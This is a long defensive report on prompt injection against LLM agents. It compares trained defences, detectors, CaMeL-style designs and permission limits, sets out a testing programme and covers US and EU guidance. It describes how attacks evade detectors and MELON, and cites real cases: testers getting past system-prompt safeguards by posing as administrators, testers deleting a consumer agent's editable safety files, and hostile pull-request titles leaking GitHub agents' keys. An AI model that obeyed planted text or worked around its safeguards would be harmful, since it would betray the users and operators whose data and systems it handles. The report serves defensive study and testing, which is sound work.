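The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to ask itself two questions before it acts: does the latest tool result try to redirect the task, and does each planned tool call serve the user's request? The training also gives feedback on individual words. For each word the agent produces, the software compares how likely it would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the planted text, and if someone had told it to obey:

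word score = log(probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to obey)

A positive score makes the word more likely in future. This helps the agent learn the difference between ignoring an attack and giving up on the task, which ordinary training often fails to teach. Llama completed 40% of normal AgentDojo tasks before training, 15% to 30% after training on the older collections, and 41% after training with PIPETTE.

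The full system also resisted the searches better than earlier trained defences. The next table gives the share of the 40 tasks in which the stronger of the two searches succeeded.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10% |

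SecOPD did much worse in this test than the 9.0% reported in its own paper, and PIPETTE could also do worse against a stronger attacker. The attacking model was small, and its instructions did not mention PIPETTE's two questions. With only 40 tasks, two successful attacks are consistent with a true success rate as high as 17%.

He, Wang and colleagues also never retrained PIPETTE-Red against the hardened agent, which might have revealed new weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues argue, based on earlier work on image recognition, that training against attacks gives real protection only if the attacks keep adapting to the model as it learns. GPT-Red's attacks adapt in this way.

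### Detectors and filters

A detector checks outside text before the agent reads it, and the software removes anything the detector flags. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models trained to recognise injections. They take little compute to run and need no change to the agent's model.

A detector can stop an attack but also ruin the agent's work. He, Wang and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen3-4B with a fixed attack that imitates the hidden markers that separate user messages from tool results.

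| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| MELON | 5.95% | 23.81% | 54.64% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard blocked nearly every attack, but the agent under attack completed only half as many tasks as it did with no defence, because PromptGuard threw out whole documents, including data the agent needed. When there was no attack, PromptGuard didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, so a company that measured task completion only in normal use would miss the problem.

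If a security agent's software deletes log entries that a detector flags, an intruder could also use the detector to hide a break-in. The intruder would add text that is certain to be flagged, and the software would delete the entry that shows the break-in. The company should instead send flagged entries to an analyst, which keeps the evidence, but an intruder could then flood the analyst with them.

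Detectors also miss attacks that read like ordinary business messages. With PromptGuard, 31% of attacks succeeded when the planted text named the agent's actual tools, compared with 42% without a defence. Many of the texts that got past detectors in Nasr and colleagues' test were polite notes about company procedure. A stricter detector would flag more of them, but also more harmless documents. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of normal tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Security data may be especially difficult, because logs and malware reports contain many suspicious words even when nobody is attacking the agent.

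The attackers in that test could see each detector's confidence score, which most real attackers cannot. Attacks might therefore take longer in practice, although people also beat the detectors.

MELON detects attacks from the agent's behaviour rather than from suspicious wording. It runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the planted text. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past this check in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had the details. The attacker wrote texts that took effect only when the agent wasn't summarising. The second run also slows the agent down. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues, normal tasks took 9 to 21 seconds on average with MELON and 4 to 8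 seconds without it.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. That seems right, as long as nobody gives the agent more power because a detector is in place.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that nothing inside a language model can reliably separate instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside it. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025).

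Suppose an analyst asks the invented company's investigation agent to find the address behind a failed login, search the logs for it and email a summary to the analyst on duty. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the analyst's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program with one line for each step, from fetching the alert to sending the email.
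2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When a step requires reading free text, the software passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the value that the program asked for, such as an address.
4. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A summary of three log entries inherits the labels of all three.
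5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow case data to go only to addresses in the staff directory.

If a log entry contains an instruction to send the case notes to an outside website, the planning model never receives it. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tool to carry it out, and the program has no line that contacts the website.

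Planted text cannot add a tool call to a plan once the software has locked it. Rewording the text doesn't change this, so the protection should also hold against adaptive attacks. But it depends on the planning model reading only trustworthy input. A poisoned tool description would reach that model directly, and a mistake in the policy or the software could let an attack through.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the values are true. The quarantined model can return the wrong address or write a false summary, and the program will use it. If the plan contains a choice, such as blocking an address only when the logs look hostile, planted text can influence which branch the program takes.

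He, Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with five fixed attacks. With Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33.29% to 1.71%. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 61.86% to 57.73% without an attack and from 44.48% to 37.05% under attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 13.48% to 1.33%. The researchers do not explain why some attacks still succeeded. In some cases, planted text may have changed a value in a permitted tool call. Both models are small, and larger ones might write better plans.

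Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a fair reason, but five of the paper's 14 authors also worked on CaMeL, so an independent test would be more convincing. The team suggests testing such designs on tasks where the agent must read outside data before it can decide what to do.

The design also has its greatest drawbacks on these tasks, such as investigating an alert. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* presents AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of these tasks. None of the eight defences it tested combined strong security with useful work and short delays. Some defences that control the agent's actions refused complex tasks early, and time and computing use rose to as much as three times the normal level.

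Later systems try to regain some of the lost flexibility. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that Fides tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness inside the agent's planner. Permissive information-flow analysis tries to identify which inputs influenced an output, so that one untrusted log entry doesn't taint an entire report. Some systems use a language model to make that judgement, but an attacker might then try to fool the model, which brings back part of the original problem.

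### Limits outside the model

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and permissions its job requires. For example, a triage agent that reads alerts and sets priorities should have no way to change a firewall. The limits can also apply to a tool's arguments. *CARI* (2026) mentions two systems that support this approach. Progent lets people write rules for how an agent may use its tools, and IsolateGPT keeps untrusted extensions apart from each other.

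Ordinary software enforces these rules, so an attacker can't change them by persuading the model. But the rules are hard to write well. If they are too strict, the agent can't do its job, and if they are too loose, an attacker can do harm with permitted actions. Some systems have a language model write the rules for each task. That model should see only the user's request, because text planted by an attacker could otherwise influence the rules.

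A closed network limits where stolen data can go. The investigation agent could fetch web pages through a separate service that connects only to approved sites, and all other connections would fail. Even if the agent obeyed an attacker's order to upload case notes, it couldn't reach the attacker's website. Data could still leave through an approved route, such as an email to an outside partner or a search term sent to a public website, so the company should restrict what the agent can send as well as where.

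Keeping passwords and keys out of the model's context prevents planted text from making the model reveal them. The software that runs a tool holds the key and adds it to the request after the model has chosen the action. The model can still misuse the tool. For example, an agent that can disable any account could disable the wrong one without knowing the administrator's password.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reviewed 41 defences and found that none protects against attacks that make an agent unavailable, for example by keeping it busy. Simple limits on time, tool calls and storage would help, as long as a person gets an alert when the agent reaches a limit.

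Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions that are hard to undo. Some models already ask for it. In the experiments for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly asked for clarification before acting, which disrupted AgentDojo's tests because they expect the agent to act at once. The paper suggests training models to seek confirmation for sensitive actions. Enforcing approval in the software around the model is safer, because an attacker could persuade a model to skip it.

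Approval becomes a weaker defence when people have to give it too often. Suppose the response agent asks for approval 300 times a day and one request is malicious. Reviewing them at one minute each takes five hours, and after weeks of harmless requests the reviewer may start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. An intruder can make it worse by triggering alerts that lead to more requests. If fixed rules handled the routine cases and left ten a day, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

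The approval screen should show the reviewer the exact action, the machine it affects and the original log entries, because the investigation agent's report may repeat the intruder's cover story. Waiting for approval can give a real intruder more time. For address blocking, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent block unknown addresses for up to an hour without approval and require approval for longer blocks.

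### Blocking the wrong server and closing the wrong alert

Suppose an intruder plants text in the invented company's logs. The intruder wants either to get a legitimate server blocked, by claiming that an attack came from its address, or to have the triage agent label a real attack as harmless.

| Defence | Blocking a legitimate server | Labelling a real attack as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
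| Detector | Stops familiar texts but misses many cover stories | Same, and may remove the evidence |
| CaMeL-style design | Stops it if the policy rejects addresses taken from outsiders' text | Cannot prevent it |
| Limits outside the model | Stop it if software protects the server's address | Cannot prevent it |

Separating the plan from the data is not enough to protect the server. The response agent's job includes blocking addresses, so the plan may already contain that step, and the planted text only has to supply the wrong address. The labels protect the server by letting the policy reject an address that came from an outsider's text.

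The customer list suggested earlier is a simpler safeguard, if it also includes the company's own servers. As long as the list is complete, checking each address against it works even if the intruder has fooled all four agents. Closed networks and hidden credentials would not help, because the response agent uses its own tool in the normal way.

No such check exists for the label. "Harmless" is a valid answer that the triage agent gives many times a day without needing special permission. In a CaMeL-style design, the quarantined model could read the false explanation and still return "harmless". The policy could block the closing of any alert on the basis of untrusted text, but nearly all the evidence in an alert is untrusted, so people would have to review almost every alert.

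The company can still limit the damage by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, as Canale did, and by checking a random sample of the alerts that the agent closes. If the agent closes 1,000 alerts a week and 20 of them are real attacks, a sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. But if an intruder needs only one alert closed, that alert has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample.

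## How is a testing programme for agents organised?

When security teams assess agents that companies already use, they often find weaknesses that laboratory tests leave out, such as passwords stored where the agent can read them. Testers should look for these weaknesses first, because they take little effort to find and make a later attack more harmful.

### What assessors find in working products

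NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the chipmaker's own red team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day, and most of them took requests through a chat. Those that the team could exploit typically had the same failures:

- No access control. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
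- Tools that run arbitrary code. A command line is the obvious example, but a tool that writes files can be enough if another program later runs the file.
- No limit on outgoing connections. An attacker can send data out, or connect directly to the machine on which the agent runs.
- Credentials in plain text. The team found access tokens in code repositories, settings files and command histories.

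A closed network slowed the team down by forcing it to do everything through the agent. The team still obtained credentials by gradually leading agents to display them in the chat. The most common safeguard was a system prompt forbidding risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The team often got past this safeguard by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

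NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common failure but does not report how many agents it tested or what share had each failure. The list is still useful because a company can check its own agents for all four failures without writing any attack text.

Another assessment, published on the legal and business article site Mondaq, covers a single consumer assistant. Using only the chat window, the testers gained full control of the cloud container in which the agent ran. The agent looked for ways around restrictions that blocked it, because its settings included an instruction to be resourceful. Its safety rules were in ordinary text files that the agent's account could change, so the testers removed them.

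The testers also had the agent write a plan for attacking the systems around it, and a message meant to hijack another user's agent. They did not carry out the plan, so it is unclear how far a real attacker would have got. The testers sell such assessments, and their account is hard to check because they do not name the product.

The most relevant case for a security team is a flaw in a security agent. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) showed that outsiders could steal credentials from three agents that work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. One was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for flaws. Its software copied the title of each proposed change straight into the prompt, and the agent had access to a command line and the project's keys. A hostile title could make the agent publish those keys in its review as if they were a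 security finding.

Similar attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Copilot had three extra protections: a filter that hides credentials from the command line, a scanner that looks for them in outgoing code, and a firewall. All three failed because other programs on the same machine still held the credentials, the scanner recognised only their usual format, and the firewall had to let the agent send code to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

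By default, GitHub withholds a project's credentials when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code, so the attack on the review agent works only against projects that have changed this setting.

Where the attack does work, no user has to act, because a new proposal starts the agent automatically. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and one of the incidents behind OWASP's list for agents, could also expose data without a click from the user. Most laboratory tests begin with a user's request and give the agent a fixed set of tools and invented data, so they cannot show who can start a real agent or which keys are stored on its machine. The invented company's triage agent has the same exposure as the review agent, since any failed login can start it.

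### A test plan for the four agents

The company can put its tests in order of cost, with checks of settings first, automated tests next and human attackers last.

1. Map inputs and permissions. Staff list the fields that outsiders can write to, the tools that each agent can call, and the passwords and keys within its reach. They put a harmless marker in each field to see which agents receive it. They also try to use each agent from an ordinary employee's account, and to reach an unapproved website from its machine. These checks cover all four of NVIDIA's failures.
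2. Choose the attacker's goals. The company might pick closing a real alert, hiding evidence, sending case notes to an outsider, blocking an important customer and getting a flawed fix installed. Each goal needs an oracle and a stop rule before anyone runs a test.
3. Fuzz each agent. A tool like AgentFuzz or ChainFuzzer looks for flaws in the software, such as the log search that runs part of a file name as code. A trace-guided fuzzer like VeriGrey then looks for text that changes the model's decisions.
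4. Fuzz the hand-offs. Testers first send malformed messages, which the receiving software should reject. They then plant markers and false facts in the triage agent's input, and measure how often each survives the next hand-off.
5. Red-team the whole pipeline. Human testers get a goal and several weeks, and may combine emails, failed logins and the shared memory. An automated attacker takes over the long, repetitive searches.
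6. Fix what the tests found. A change to a tool or a permission is usually better than a new sentence in the prompt, because the model can ignore the sentence.
7. Retest with the old attacks, new variants and ordinary work.

Step 1 also helps the company plan the budget for step 3. Suppose five fields reach the triage agent and two of the goals depend on its verdict, which makes ten combinations of field and goal. If the runs are independent, 30 runs of each combination (300 in total) give the fuzzer about a 79% chance of finding a given weakness that shows up in 5% of that combination's runs. The company could then spend most of its remaining budget on the fields where planted text changed the trace.

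Fixes also need to be retested repeatedly. If an attack worked in one run out of five before the fix, a single failed attempt afterwards is almost no evidence that the fix works. If the fix had done nothing, fourteen attempts in a row would fail only about 4% of the time. But the fix may have stopped only that exact attack. After Guan's report, Anthropic blocked the command that had exposed the keys, and Guan points out that a different command gives the same result. Retests should therefore include new variants of the attack, written by someone other than the developer who wrote the fix.

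The ordinary work in step 7 should include alerts with strange but harmless login names. Otherwise the company could install a fix that makes the triage agent abandon any alert that looks odd.

### What evidence to keep

For every successful attack, testers should keep:

- the attack text as they planted it, and as it appeared in the model's context after the logging software had shortened or changed it;
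- the complete trace, and a record of network connections from outside the sandbox;
- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and permissions, with all settings;
- a copy of the test data, so that someone else can repeat the run;
- the oracle's verdict, and the name of the person who checked it.

They also need the number of failed attempts for each goal.

US agencies give similar advice for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should preserve the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. A company that rents its model cannot save the weights, but it can record the exact version. It should finish investigating a serious finding quickly, because it may be unable to repeat a test once the supplier retires that version.

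The archive of attack texts is dangerous because the investigation agent searches old cases, and a saved attack could hijack it during a real incident. The company should store the archive where no agent can read it, and cancel any real password or key that appeared in a test.

### Which changes need a new test

A test result applies only to the version of the pipeline that was tested. The table shows the minimum tests that the company should repeat after each kind of change.

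| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model may fall for texts that the old one ignored | Text fuzzing of agents that use it, hand-offs, a short red-team exercise |
| Prompt or report format | Different wording can change how the agent treats planted text | Text fuzzing of that agent, and the hand-off after it |
| Tool or tool description | New code may have flaws, and a description can influence the use of other tools | Map, software fuzzing, text fuzzing of every agent that reads the description |
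| Permission | A known weakness may now do more damage | Map, attacker goals, red-team test of the newly possible actions |

Prompt changes are easy to underestimate. In Nakajima's forensic test, the analyst's wording alone decided whether the attack on one model succeeded.

A permission change calls for reviewing old findings as well as running new tests. Suppose the company accepted a weakness in the investigation agent's reports because a person had to approve any action based on them. If the response agent later gets permission to disable accounts without approval, that decision no longer makes sense, even though the investigation agent has not changed.

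Suppliers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so the company should ask for a fixed version where it can and run a small set of saved attacks every week. A sudden rise in successful attacks is a good reason to run a full test. Even if the saved attacks still fail, new ones may succeed.

### What official guidance recommends

No US government document described here creates a binding duty to test agents, and much of the detailed advice is unfinished. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents suggested several roles for government, including providing practical guidance on how to adapt these principles.

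Readers searching for that guidance may need new terms, because under an executive order of September 29, 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents with the new terms in their titles also cover ordinary agents.

The following documents are the most useful for the company's plan:

- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks such as poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and misuse of people's trust in an agent. It is a good check for gaps in the list of attacker goals, though a list of risks cannot settle how much testing is enough.
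- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025. It is closer to a test plan, with 12 categories that include attacks on memory, attacks on several agents at once and gaps in the record of what an agent did.
- MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It gives testers common names for their findings. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an extension of the catalogue among the requests that organisations sent to the government.
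- On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its own classification of attacks, with a new index for attacks on agents. It is open for comment until December 18, so the terms may still change.
- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is meant to adapt the institute's main catalogue of security controls to AI. It will have separate parts for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only part with a published outline covers models that make predictions.

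The most concrete US advice is for AI developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document from the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends minimal permissions, a short list of allowed network connections, and red-teaming of the controls by people and AI systems before use. It advises using AI systems for this red-teaming only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but add that companies using such agents may also apply them.

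The document's definition of an "SI control incident" could cause confusion. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If an intruder's login name led the response agent to block a customer, that would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

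The older definition also fits agents poorly. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing incident rules do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guidance. Until then, the company should write its own rule for who investigates when an agent with valid permissions causes harm.

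Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use another NIST draft, the voluntary Cyber AI Profile, to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A dated test plan with results and fixes would be useful evidence in court.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its testing duties fall mainly on the companies that develop models and high-risk systems. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026. It kept the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) but postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

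| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: carry out and document adversarial tests of the model, and protect it against cyberattacks | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| Article 15: make the system resistant to errors and to outsiders who try to manipulate it | Providers of high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | December 2, 2027 |
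| Article 15, as above | Providers of high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The Act applies the term "systemic risk" to the most capable models, and presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 is about large-scale harm from the model itself, so a developer could meet this duty while a customer's agent remained easy to hijack through its logs.

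The invented company's agents are probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The triage agent could become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate its employees' behaviour, because the list also covers monitoring workers.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may well apply to the company already, because login names and emails often contain personal data. Article 32 calls for regular tests of security measures, in proportion to the risk. The article does not prescribe a method, so the company has to choose one and be able to defend the choice.

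### Reporting a flaw in a model's behaviour

A conventional software flaw is usually in code that one supplier maintains. The supplier releases a corrected version, and a CVE entry lists the versions that users need to replace. With prompt injection, three parties can each fix part of the problem. The model's developer can train the model to resist, which takes time and rarely works completely. The maker of the agent software can remove a tool or keep credentials away from the model. The company that uses the agent can reduce its permissions, often on the same day.

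A tester should inform all three, starting with whoever can prevent the harmful action. If a login name can get a customer blocked, the company can add a check against its customer list at once, while the model's developer works on the underlying weakness.

Suppliers do not always treat such reports like those of ordinary flaws. Anthropic rated Guan's attack on its review agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report as a known issue, reopened it after Guan supplied technical proof, and paid $500. Guan mentions no CVE entry or public security advisory for any of the three, although Anthropic updated its documentation.

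The replies suggest a reason. Anthropic answered that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub described an "architectural limitation" it already knew about. A supplier can reward a useful report without accepting that its product is defective, but a CVE entry would come close to admitting a defect. An entry also normally identifies affected versions, which is difficult for a design limit that may have no corrected version.

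These reasons are weak from a user's point of view. Many projects stay on a fixed version of an automated tool, so they would not receive Anthropic's change and might never hear of the problem. EchoLeak received a CVE identifier, so the CVE system can handle at least some flaws of this kind. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among the organisations that raised the idea of shared infrastructure with NIST, including a similar database for AI flaws. A useful entry would have to give the model, the agent software, the permissions and the success rate over repeated attempts, since the same attack text may fail in a slightly different set-up.

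Researchers also disagree about whether to publish the attack text. Publishing it lets other companies test their own agents and outsiders check whether a claimed attack or fix works. It can also pressure a supplier that has dismissed a report. Keeping the text secret may achieve little, because a skilled attacker can often rebuild it from a description of the idea.

A published attack can work on many products, because attacks that beat a resistant model usually work on weaker ones too. With a conventional software flaw, users can install a fix before attackers catch up, but here there may be no fix. Publishing an attack also makes it less useful for later tests.

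A reasonable rule is to publish the full text of an attack once users can apply a fix that prevents the harmful action, such as a narrower permission. Before that, the finder can share the text with the affected suppliers and with testers who agree to keep it private, and tell the public which products, tools and permissions are involved. Users can then switch off the dangerous tool without waiting for a better model.
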